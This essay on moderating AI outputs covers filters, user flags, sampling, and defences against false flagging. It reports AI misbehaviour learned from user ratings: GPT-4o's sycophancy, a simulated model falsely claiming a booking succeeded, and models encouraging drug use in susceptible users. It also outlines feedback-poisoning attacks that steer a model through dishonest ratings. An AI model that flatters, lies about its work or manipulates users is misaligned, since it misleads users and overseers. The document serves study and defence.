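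The ban did not keep the user off ChatGPT. OpenAI later told the Canadian government that it had found a second account. It also said that under criteria it had changed since June 2025, it would now report the first account to the police. Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented a shooting eight months later, and Canadian police already knew the user from earlier visits about mental health.

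A lower threshold for calling the police would produce more false positives. Suppose an operator bans 10,000 people a year for violent conversations, and one of them is planning an attack. If it reports them all, the police receive 9,999 mistaken reports about things people wrote in private, perhaps for a novel. If it reports only the 100 that its staff find most alarming, at least 99 of the reports are still mistaken, and it may miss the attacker. Companies could help outsiders judge where to set the threshold by publishing how many accounts they ban for violence, how many of those they report to the police and how many of the banned users come back.

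## Which method yields better data for training

Every block and flag leaves a record that an operator can use to train its filter, train the model that writes the outputs, or estimate how often the system fails. Records that suit one purpose can be misleading for another.

A screen labels every output as harmful or acceptable, but each label is only the classifier's estimate. If it blocks a harmless scene from a novel, the log doesn't show the mistake, because nobody read the scene. A flag records a person's judgement, but only about a released output that someone saw and minded enough to report, so an output without a flag isn't necessarily one that people approved of.

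### Labels that depend on earlier decisions

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) examines data in which the true outcome is known only for cases that an earlier decision let through. Its example is bail, where researchers can find out whether a defendant would have returned to court only if the judge released them. Among defendants with similar written records, judges may release only the few who made a good impression in the courtroom, which the records leave out. A program trained on those few would underestimate the risk from the rest.

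Their solution, called contraction, relies on some judges releasing more people than others. They start with defendants whom lenient judges released, since those outcomes are known. The program rejects the riskiest of these until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and the researchers then compare how many of the remaining defendants failed to return with how many of the stricter judge's did. An AI operator could create similar variation by using a looser threshold on a random share of outputs that could do only mild harm.

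*Apple tasting* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 2000) gives a mathematical version of the problem. A learner sees items one at a time, accepts or rejects each, and finds out whether an item was good only if it accepts it. An overcautious learner can keep rejecting good items forever, because it learns nothing from the ones it rejects.

To escape this, the learner has to accept some items that it expects to be bad. Suppose an operator would block *T* outputs and instead releases a random share of them, *s*, to see what happens. It releases *sT* outputs as tests. If the filter wrongly blocks one kind of output, about 1/*s* of that kind will come up before a test reveals the error. If a test costs as much as a wrong block, the total cost is roughly:

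*sT* + 1/*s*

The total number of tests and wrong blocks is lowest when the operator tests a share *s* = 1/√*T* of *T* outputs. For a million outputs, the operator would test 1 in 1,000, running about 1,000 tests and making about 1,000 wrong blocks before discovering the error.

*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) showed that this square root is typical of a whole class of problems. If one of the rules the learner is considering is perfect, the expected number of mistakes over *T* decisions in the worst case stays constant, grows with √*T*, or grows in proportion to *T*. The √*T* case never occurs when the learner always finds out the right answer. Nearly all the early methods for apple tasting made random choices. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* later showed that a learner can manage without them, but random tests are simple and also let the operator estimate its error rate.

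AI operators can check what they reject more easily than judges or apple tasters can, because a blocked output still exists. A trained reviewer can read it in private, so the operator can test its filter without releasing anything harmful, although the reviewer can judge only the text.

### Reviewing a sample of blocked outputs

Suppose users ask a chatbot for 10,000 fictional poisoning scenes a month, and 200 of the scenes contain usable instructions. A crude keyword filter blocks 9,000 scenes and releases 1,000. The operator trains a new classifier on the log, counting blocked scenes as harmful and released ones as acceptable. If the classifier can recognise a poisoning scene but cannot tell the dangerous ones from the rest, it will rate every scene 90% likely to be harmful and block them all. At the next retraining, every scene in the log will count as harmful.

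The operator now picks 2% of the blocked scenes at random and asks trained staff to read them. Reading these 200 scenes takes less than seven hours at two minutes each.

| Source of the labels | Harmful | Acceptable | Implied chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter's log | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| New classifier's log | 10,000 | 0 | 100% |
| Staff review of 200 blocked scenes | 4 | 196 | 2% |

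In the next retraining, each reviewed scene stands for 50 blocked ones. The sample is small, so the true share of harmful scenes could be from about 0.5% to 5%, but even that range shows the log was badly wrong. Under the expected-loss rule, the operator would release the scenes if the harm were mild and the threshold 45%. If the harm were severe and the threshold 0.1%, it would keep blocking them, knowing that it was blocking about 49 acceptable scenes for each harmful one. It would also have some correctly labelled examples for training the classifier to tell the two apart.

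The sample has to be random. Statisticians often correct a lopsided sample by giving more weight to the kinds of case it under-represents. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that this works only if every case had some chance of entering the sample, which is rarely true of selective labels. If the filter always blocks a certain kind of scene and nobody reviews any of them, the sample contains no scenes of that kind to weight.

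Many platforms send reviewers only the doubtful cases. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes the usual practice, in which software removes posts that score above a high threshold, keeps those below a low one, and sends the rest to reviewers. This focuses reviewers' time on the posts where they are most likely to change the immediate decision. But a poisoning scene wrongly scored at 90% would never reach a reviewer, so the filter's most confident mistakes would go uncorrected.

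Reviewers' time is scarce. Lykouris and Weng cite figures from 2023 of about 60 billion Facebook posts a month and 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer. Their algorithm sends some posts to reviewers just to get a label, when it is still unclear whether posts of that type are harmful on average. It allows only one such post in the queue at a time, and reviewers take it first. In their simulations, the algorithm worked better than one that chose posts only for the benefit to the current decision.

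Their model assumes that reviewers always judge outputs correctly, which is optimistic. A reviewer who knows that the filter blocked a scene may be inclined to agree. An operator can reduce this bias by mixing blocked and released outputs in the same queue and hiding the filter's decision.

### Weighting flags

Reviewing blocked outputs reveals false positives. Flags can help find the harmful outputs that screening missed and released. Sometimes a few flags are enough, since a filter can learn to stop a type of jailbreak from a single example. But an operator that trains on raw flags will focus most on the harms that people most readily report.

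Researchers have studied a similar problem in medicine, where records show a disease only in patients who went to a doctor. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* explains that the chance of a visit can depend on a patient's income and how bad the symptoms are. The chance that a true case gets a label is called its propensity score. For a harmful AI output, this is the chance that somebody sees it multiplied by the chance that a person who sees it reports it. Dividing the number of confirmed flags by this score gives an estimate of the number of harmful outputs. The table shows an invented example.

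| Harm | Confirmed flags | Chance that somebody sees it | Chance of a report if seen | Propensity score | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake nudes in a public gallery | 90 | 90% | 50% | 45% | 200 |
| Wrong doses in private chats | 20 | 100% | 1% | 1% | 2,000 |

In the flags alone, fake nudes appear more than four times as common as wrong doses, but in the weighted figures, wrong doses appear ten times as common as fake nudes.

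The operator can use the same weights to train a filter. Suppose the 20 flagged doses come from 100,000 answers about medicine. Each flagged answer counts as 100 harmful examples, which makes 2,000. About 1,980 of the other 99,980 answers contain errors that nobody reported, so the operator subtracts 99 acceptable examples for each flag, leaving 98,000. Otherwise, the training data would label most wrong doses as acceptable.

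If the propensity score is really 2%, there are only 1,000 wrong doses, so a small error in the score changes the estimate a lot. If nobody reports a certain harm, the operator has no flags to multiply. The best way to check the scores is to have experts review a random sample of answers and count how many of the bad ones users had flagged.

### Measuring how often the system fails

Operators need a random sample to measure their failure rate whether they screen outputs or rely on flags. A screen's log shows what the screen blocked, including outputs it blocked by mistake, and the number of flags depends on people's willingness to report. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general form of this problem, in which the data available for judging a new system usually come from the decisions of the system it would replace.

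Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can be especially misleading. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed AI system whose ratings suggested that 34% of answers were good, when the corrected estimate was 83%. Unhappy users would need to be only about nine and a half times as likely as happy users to leave a rating to produce that gap.

The two Cisco researchers tested ways of correcting such ratings on a public dataset. They treated GPT-4's scores as the truth and simulated users who rated some answers more often than others. A plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their best method groups conversations by topic, estimates quality within each group, and weights the groups by their share of all traffic. It was off by only 4 to 13 points, but only when the researchers supplied rough information about how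 often satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings. Without that information, similar methods were off by 22 to 33 points.

More ratings would not solve this problem. If 34% of ratings are positive, the system may be good but its unhappy users more likely to leave ratings, or it may be bad and all its users equally likely to leave them. A small random sample graded by experts is a safer way to tell which is true than the numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest using those numbers, but the thumbs-down count rises both when answers are bad and when critics are more vocal.

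Changes over time are also hard to measure from user ratings. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations with Claude that could distort people's beliefs or decisions. Among the chats that users chose to rate, the share of such conversations seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The conversations may have become riskier, or a different group of people may have started rating them. A random sample from each period would have ruled out the second explanation.

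Random samples work well for common failures but badly for rare ones. If 1 answer in 100 contains a factual error, reviewing 10,000 answers gives an estimate of roughly 0.8% to 1.2%. But when reviewers find no failures in a sample of *n* outputs, the operator can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it is below one in a million would take 3 million reviews, or 25,000 hours at 30 seconds each.

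An operator can save time by sampling suspicious outputs more heavily and adjusting for this afterwards. Suppose it reviews 2,000 of the 10,000 outputs that its classifier scored highest, and 2,000 of the other 990,000. If it finds 16 harmful outputs in the first group and none in the second, its best estimate is 80 harmful outputs overall, but there could still be nearly 1,500 more among the low scorers. For the rarest and most severe harms, paying people to attack the system is a more practical test, although it measures how easily the system fails, not how often.

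### The GPT-4o update

Training the model itself on users' ratings carries a different risk, because the model may learn to please people rather than help them. This happened with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which caused ChatGPT to flatter its users.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's reinforcement learning. In this training, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

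A small change in the weights can be enough to make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one. Suppose the honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the signal from users, while the flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the users' signal has a weight of *w* and the main signal 1 − *w*, the flattering answer scores higher overall once *w* exceeds one third. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its own.

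OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not include a test for flattery. Some expert testers had doubts about the model's behaviour, but the company gave more weight to users' approval in a small trial.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained that the model had become fawning, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

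The case counts both for and against relying on users. Their complaints helped expose the fault, and OpenAI fixed it quickly. But users' ratings had helped cause it, and OpenAI had gone ahead because users in the trial approved. People who complained could explain what was wrong, but a thumbs-up recorded only that somebody liked an answer at the time.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its second account, the company promised to test for flattery and to hold back a model that behaves badly even if trial users like it. The later promises are easier to keep because long-term satisfaction takes time to appear and depends on much besides the model's answers.

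### Models that learn to please

Meta ran into a milder version of the problem when it trained a chatbot to earn more heart emojis. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) found that Meta AI users gave hearts to about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a message would get a heart. They then combined its scores with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested two new versions of the chatbot on real users.

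| Version | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for hearts | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate reward | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Strong reward | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The strong version earned about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages but was much less helpful. Users often give a heart to a friendly goodbye, so this version began saying goodbye even when users weren't leaving. The reward model also gave low scores to justified refusals and was poor at telling true answers from false ones. An operator that trained on hearts alone would therefore undermine its own safety rules.

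The reward model was much better at predicting hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta observed. It is useful for checking whether people will like a new version, as long as the operator measures accuracy and safety separately.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already produced much worse behaviour in a simulation in 2024. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on ratings from simulated users. Each round of training made the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that had earned a thumbs-up and less likely to give those that had earned a thumbs-down.

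In one set of conversations, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another set, the model acted as a therapist and learned to encourage harmful habits, such as drug use, because some simulated users approved.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible in this way. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and manipulated them, while treating everyone else properly. An average rating, or a random sample of a few dozen chats, could easily have missed this. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed little change.

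Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to stop the manipulation, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped. But in the booking test, the trained model stopped lying about the booking and instead tried to talk users out of travelling, which was harder for the second model to detect.

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments do not show how often real users would reward it. The trained model was also small by today's standards, though the researchers saw similar behaviour in a 27-billion-parameter model. The GPT-4o episode suggests that the basic incentive is real, since ChatGPT's actual users rewarded flattery. Those users were not trying to corrupt the model, unlike people who give dishonest feedback.

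### Feedback in ordinary conversations

Few people click a rating button, but many react to an answer in their next message. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) compared these two kinds of feedback in Cider Chat, a coding assistant at Google. Over nine weeks, 372 users had about 6,300 conversations with it, totaling about 36,000 turns, and clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only about 200 of them (0.6%). Software that judged the tone of users' follow-up messages could use far more of the conversations.

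Users' follow-up messages are plentiful but hard to interpret. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 public conversations. More than half of the messages in later turns contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. Some of the praise was harmful as training data because users were praising a chatbot for answering a request it should have refused. *WildReward* (2026), which examined 10,000 exchanges, found users complaining about correct refusals.

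Liu and colleagues also tested whether complaints can improve a model. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to the questions in 20,000 conversations, then trained smaller models on those answers. The table shows results for one of these, Vicuna-7B, using conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. MT-Bench has short questions, while WildBench has longer and harder ones. Higher scores are better on both.

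| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers in randomly chosen conversations | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers where users had complained, ignoring the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers where users had complained, using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Training on the complaints helped the model with short questions but made it worse at hard ones than before. Complaints are often about what one person wanted, and a model that learns to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

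Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such studies underrate feedback because they use AI judges. They collected 1,000 real complaints and asked two models to improve each criticized answer, with and without seeing the complaint. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. The smaller model fixed it in 53% and 26% of cases, respectively.

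The researchers then had an AI judge choose the better version in cases where only the one written with the complaint had fixed the problem. The judge chose the corrected answer just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. It tended to favour improvements in style. An operator that uses an AI judge to decide whether user feedback is worth having may therefore discard corrections that the judge could not have made itself.

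The fix rates are less certain than they look, because they also come from an AI judge. On the real complaints, the judge agreed only weakly with a human annotator, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was much better, at 0.81, in a separate test where the researchers planted errors in good answers. Feedback raised the fix rate in that test too, from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller. In these experiments, feedback was used to fix individual answers, not to train a model, so they do not overturn the WildBench result.

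In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) report that training on just 14,000 interactions from WildChat made models better at following instructions without losing other abilities. Models trained on a random, unfiltered set of conversations also got better at following instructions, but became slightly worse at mathematics and coding. Raw feedback can therefore be useful, but operators get more from it if they filter it first.

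Feedback that reflects personal taste needs to be filtered out. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, that feedback is useful in that conversation, but the next person who asks may want meat. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort the complaints and found that only 47.9% applied to everyone asking the same question.

Operators can also ask for more useful flags. In the test with planted errors, Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared feedback explaining how to fix an answer with feedback indicating only that something was wrong, which is about all that a thumbs-down conveys. Feedback with an explanation raised the fix rate by 9 percentage points for the larger model and 32 for the smaller, compared with 3 and 10 for feedback without one. Asking users what the answer should have said would probably produce fewer flags than offering a single button, but each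 flag could be about three times as useful.

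## Dishonest flags and poisoned feedback

Adversarial flagging means reporting acceptable outputs in bad faith to get them removed or to change the system. A form that asks users what an answer should have said gives the operator useful information when the user is honest, but a dishonest user can fill it in to make a false complaint look convincing.

Some people file dishonest flags to take down other people's content, such as a rival's picture or a critic's post. Others want to overwhelm reviewers with false reports to delay real ones. A newer aim is to steer a model that learns from users' ratings, so that it gives everybody a false answer. Attackers have to see content to flag it, so private chats are fairly safe from takedown attempts. But anyone can rate answers in their own chats, so privacy doesn't prevent steering.

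### How common bad faith is

Kayes, Kourtellis and colleagues (2015), in *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering*, studied 10 million reports that users of Yahoo Answers made in 2012 and 2013. The site let people report as much as they liked and did not penalise false reports, but human inspectors checked each report before deleting anything. The number of reports each user made correlated with the number that inspectors upheld at 0.80 for questions and 0.92 for answers, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The researchers concluded that users were generally not exploiting the system.

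These correlations do not measure the share of reports that were valid. The correlation would have been 1 even if inspectors had upheld exactly half of every user's reports. But users who made many valid reports did not tend to receive many themselves, so the people policing the site were mostly not the ones breaking its rules. This also suggests that users reported in good faith.

Even a small share of malicious reports can do a lot of harm to a few people. If 1% of 10 million reports were malicious, those 100,000 reports would be enough to target 1,000 people 100 times each. In December 2021 Meta said it had removed a network in Vietnam that had filed hundreds, sometimes thousands, of complaints against activists and other government critics. Some of the network's accounts impersonated their targets and then reported the real accounts as fake. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of Chinese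 celebrities' fans, who openly organised on the social network Weibo to report posts that criticised their idols.

A sudden burst of flags does not prove dishonesty. Zhang and colleagues also mention Taylor Swift's fans, who reported fake pornographic images of her on X. An operator that ignored every coordinated campaign would have ignored their reports too.

### Creators who believe flags silenced them

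For *The assemblages of flagging and de-platforming against marginalised content creators*, Carolina Are interviewed Instagram and TikTok users who believed that malicious flags had led to their removal. She treats such flagging as a form of online abuse and describes the emotional and financial damage it did. For *The Emotional and Financial Impact of De-Platforming on Creators at the Margins*, Are and Briggs surveyed 123 people removed from the two platforms after posting nudity or content related to sex work.

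These studies are better evidence of the effects of removal than of its causes. Platforms also search for nudity automatically, so some of these creators might have lost their accounts without being flagged. *Flagging as a silencing tool* (Are, 2024) points out that people who lose their accounts cannot be sure whether flags were responsible. The platforms have the records that would settle the question, and they could tell a creator whether a report had prompted the removal without revealing who sent it.

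### Copyright complaints for ransom

A recent Instagram scam shows the link between complaint and removal more clearly. Bradbury (2026) reports in *Copyright scammers get Instagram accounts suspended and demand payment* that criminals send false copyright complaints about an account until Meta suspends it, then demand money to withdraw them. Meta says only rights holders and their representatives may complain, but it does not check identities before acting. One owner paid $50 in cryptocurrency because he expected Meta to take weeks to deal with his case, and the scammers immediately targeted him again.

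*Instagram creators hit by new fake copyright strike scam* (The News International, 2026) reports that one victim who paid $50 had more than 1.5 million followers, so a complaint that costs almost nothing to send can cut a creator off from a very large audience. In a separate case in India, Meta acknowledged that 13 copyright notices against one user were fraudulent and restored the account.

A platform has less legal reason to act on an ordinary flag before checking it than on a formal copyright notice. But the scam shows the danger of any system that counts complaints and suspends before checking them. If an AI company automatically hid a shared picture after ten flags, for example, anyone with ten accounts could get a picture hidden.

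### Whether a few votes can change a model

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one ordinary user could change what a model tells everyone. The simulated attacker could write prompts and vote on the answers, but could not edit the answers or the training data directly. In the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 200 of the attacker's ratings mixed with 1,800 ordinary ones.

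When choosing between two statements, the model picked a false one about an invented animal 5% of the time before the attack and 51% to 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Random guessing would give 50%, so the attack mostly destroyed the model's preference for the right answer. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%.

The attack was much weaker on open questions, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. The model generally kept its original answers about the animal and the news. In a preliminary test where the attacker supplied half of the 10,000 ratings, only 16% of answers contained the false content. But after the standard attack, 60% of the model's answers to open coding questions contained the security flaw that the attacker had promoted. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can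 already do than to teach it a new falsehood.

Other users' honest ratings gave less protection than one might expect. In the two-choice test on financial news, the model still chose the false statement 73% of the time when honest ratings outnumbered the attacker's by 100 to 1. The number of dishonest ratings mattered more than their share of the total. A large operator may therefore not be protected by its size, although the experiment used only about 10,000 ratings and included no commercial system. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so an operator that checked only such scores would miss the attack.

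### Telling helpers from trolls

GPT-4o learned to flatter users in 2025 from sincere feedback, so removing malicious users would not have prevented it. Removing them can help when the feedback is dishonest. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, trained a classifier on messages labelled safe or unsafe by simulated users, half of them honest "helpers" and half "trolls".

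The researchers split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and used it to predict the labels in the remaining part. A user who disagrees with the model once may have made an honest mistake, but one who disagrees repeatedly is suspicious. The most successful method discards everything from users who disagree too often, then discards any of the remaining users' labels that look wrong. The table shows the final classifier's error rate, which was 4% with only honest users and no filtering.

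| What the trolls do | No defence | Checking each label | Checking users and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse most labels | 31% | 19% | 12% |
| Label everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% |
| Label everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% |
| Send only disguised abuse, labelled safe | 21% | 31% | 28% |

Trolls who label everything unsafe resemble people who flag acceptable outputs. Judging users by their whole record more than halved the damage these trolls did, but it was worse than doing nothing against trolls who sent only disguised abuse. Ju and colleagues suggest this is partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such abuse, so the model had nothing to compare the trolls' labels with. An operator could add some examples labelled by its own staff.

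The researchers also tried a related method on 527 messages from real conversations with BlenderBot 3. Judging each message together with the same person's other messages found more of the bad ones than judging it alone. But the test used what people typed to the chatbot, not their ratings of its answers, so it does not show that the method catches dishonest votes.

### Weighting flags by the reporter's record

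An operator can apply the same idea to flags by counting some people's reports more heavily than others'. It starts with the odds that an output is harmful before anyone has flagged it. For each flag, it then multiplies the odds by this ratio:

chance that this person flags a harmful output ÷ chance that this person flags an acceptable one

Suppose 0.5% of outputs are harmful, which makes the starting odds of harm 1 to 199. Reliable reporters flag 40% of the harmful outputs they see and 2% of the acceptable ones, a ratio of 20. Unreliable reporters flag 11% of the harmful outputs and 10% of the acceptable ones, a ratio of 1.1.

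| Flags | Combined ratio | Chance that the output is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5% |
| 3 from reliable reporters | 20³ = 8,000 | 97.6% |
| 30 from unreliable reporters | 1.1³⁰ ≈ 17 | 8% |
| 3 from reliable reporters, 2 of them copied | 20 | 9% |

People who see an output and do not flag it also provide evidence. A reliable reporter leaves 60% of harmful outputs and 98% of acceptable ones unflagged, a ratio of about 0.61. If three more reliable reporters had seen the output and not flagged it, the 97.6% probability that it is harmful would fall to about 90%.

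Multiplying the ratios is correct only if people decide independently. Zhang and colleagues interviewed someone who flagged posts without seeing them, on a friend's word, which added nothing to what the friend already knew. If two of the three reliable reporters simply trusted the third, the operator has one person's judgement, and the chance of harm is 9%.

Copying also lets a large campaign overwhelm the weights. If the operator treats every flag as independent, 95 unreliable reporters count for more than three reliable ones. The operator could instead count flags as one report when they arrive together from accounts that often flag the same things. That would undercount honest reporters reacting to the same shocking picture, so a burst of flags should still prompt a review of the output.

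### Detective and CURB

In practice an operator has to learn how reliable each user is. *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm called Detective that does this for users who flag fake news. It keeps a record of how each user responded to stories that experts later checked. Each day it picks an accuracy for each user at random from the range that fits their record, and uses these accuracies to estimate the chance that each story is fake. It multiplies that chance by the number of people who have yet to see the story, sends the highest-scoring stories to an expert, and blocks those the expert finds fake. It then updates the users' records with the expert's decisions.

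The random element gives users with short records a chance to prove themselves. An algorithm that always used its best estimate of each user's accuracy might never identify a newcomer who was an excellent judge, just as an overcautious apple taster never learns which of the rejected apples were good.

The researchers simulated stories and flags on a map of the connections among 4,039 real Facebook users. Every day 25 stories appeared, and an expert could check five. Good users were right 90% of the time, spammers were wrong 90% of the time, and the rest guessed. Detective did nearly as well as a method given the list of fake stories in advance. It remained effective even when most users were spammers, because a flag from someone who is reliably wrong suggests that the story is true.

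Real attackers would be harder to handle. An attacker could report honestly for months to build up a good record, then lie about one target. The test did not cover this because the simulated users had a fixed accuracy.

Kim, Tabibian and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging the Crowd to Detect and Reduce the Spread of Fake News*, worked on when to send a flagged story for checking. Waiting for more flags makes the decision more certain, but more people see the story in the meantime. Under their algorithm, CURB, the chance of sending a story for checking at any moment is proportional to:

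(*p*₀ + (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × share of viewers who flagged it) × views per hour

Here *p*₁ is the chance that a story is false if a given viewer flagged it, and *p*₀ is the chance if that viewer did not. In the researchers' tests, about 15% of stories were fake, and viewers flagged 30% of the fake stories they saw and 1% of the genuine ones. That makes *p*₁ about 84% and *p*₀ about 11%. A story with 1,000 views an hour that 2% of viewers have flagged scores about 126, while one with 20 views an hour that 30% have flagged scores about 7. CURB gives priority to the first story because it is spreading faster, even though the second is more likely to be false.

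The tests used 46 real stories from Twitter and 156 from Weibo, with simulated views and flags. In most cases CURB prevented more exposure to false stories than simpler rules, such as checking a story once it had a certain number of flags. But CURB treats all flaggers as equally reliable, and Kim and colleagues leave dishonest flaggers to future work. False flags could push a true story up the queue, which would waste a fact-checker's time but would not remove the story.

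### Review, vetting and limits on each account

Having a person check each flag before removing anything protects acceptable outputs, as it did on Yahoo Answers, but it also lets attackers flood the review queue. If reviewers can handle 10,000 flags a day and receive 8,000 honest ones, an attacker who adds 6,000 false flags a day creates a backlog of 20,000 within five days. A new report then waits two days, which is far too late for a post on a fast-moving network.

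The operator can merge flags about one output into a single case, so 1,000 complaints about the same picture need only one review. Attackers can get around this by flagging many different outputs. A daily limit on flags from each account makes that harder, and sorting the queue by severity and by reporters' track records lets reviewers reach the most urgent cases first.

Some operators vet flaggers and read their reports first, as under the EU's rules on trusted flaggers. Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' study thought some people's flags deserved priority, but they disagreed about whose. Several favoured celebrities and political leaders because of their large audiences, but prioritising those flags would also give powerful people a faster way to silence critics. Others preferred to use a person's reporting history. Even vetted flaggers need occasional checks, since an organisation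 can be biased and a criminal can steal its account.

For training, the operator can limit how many ratings it uses from each account. With a limit of five, someone would need 40 accounts to add 200 dishonest ratings. The limit also discards honest feedback from the most active users. Before releasing a newly trained model, the operator can compare it with the old one on factual questions and coding tasks and investigate any answers that got worse.

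### What the defences cost honest users

Reputation systems put newcomers at a disadvantage. Suppose an operator treats every new account as though it had already made ten reports, three of them correct, and gives quick reviews only to accounts whose reports are correct at least 60% of the time. A new user would need eight correct reports in a row to qualify. A woman who joins to report one fake nude of herself would never qualify, although she knows better than anyone that she did not consent. Reports of severe harm should therefore go to a reviewer quickly, whatever the reporter's record.

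Penalties for false reports can also deter honest people from reporting. Kayes and colleagues suggest that Yahoo may have avoided such penalties so as not to discourage good citizenship. An operator can avoid deterring honest people by penalising only those who repeatedly send obviously unfounded reports, as the Digital Services Act allows. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (Shim and Jhaver, 2024), a survey experiment with 2,936 Americans, found that participants expected platforms to stop people from using flags to take down acceptable posts.

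People who flag also risk retaliation. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants received abusive private messages after criticising and flagging a post, and another feared that a moderator with bad intentions could see her personal details. Several others wanted everyone to see who had flagged what, which would make retaliation easier and encourage people to copy each other's flags. An operator can keep a reporter's identity on record, restrict which staff can see it, and tell the person reported only what the complaint was about. But it cannot promise complete anonymity. If a user shares a chat that falsely accuses one neighbour of stealing parcels, that user will easily guess who complained.

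### Who can attack, and who notices

People also try to evade screens, as the paid attacks on Anthropic's classifiers showed. Screening and flagging differ in who can attack them and who is likely to find out.

| Attack | Who can try it | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Evading a screen | Anyone who can send a prompt | The operator, if it reviews conversations later |
| False flags to remove an output | Anyone who can see the output | The person who shared it, who may not learn the reason |
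| Flooding reviewers | Anyone with enough accounts | The reviewers, as the queue grows |
| Dishonest ratings | Anyone whose ratings the operator uses for training | Possibly nobody until the model's answers change |

The victim of a false flag can appeal if the operator tells them what happened. Dishonest ratings, however, can affect people unconnected to the attacker, and a user who receives a false answer or insecure code as a result will probably think it is an ordinary mistake.

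An operator can rule out poisoned feedback by not training on users' ratings. Anthropic trained its first screen on synthetic examples, which outsiders could not rate. A chatbot developer that did the same would also lose users' honest corrections.
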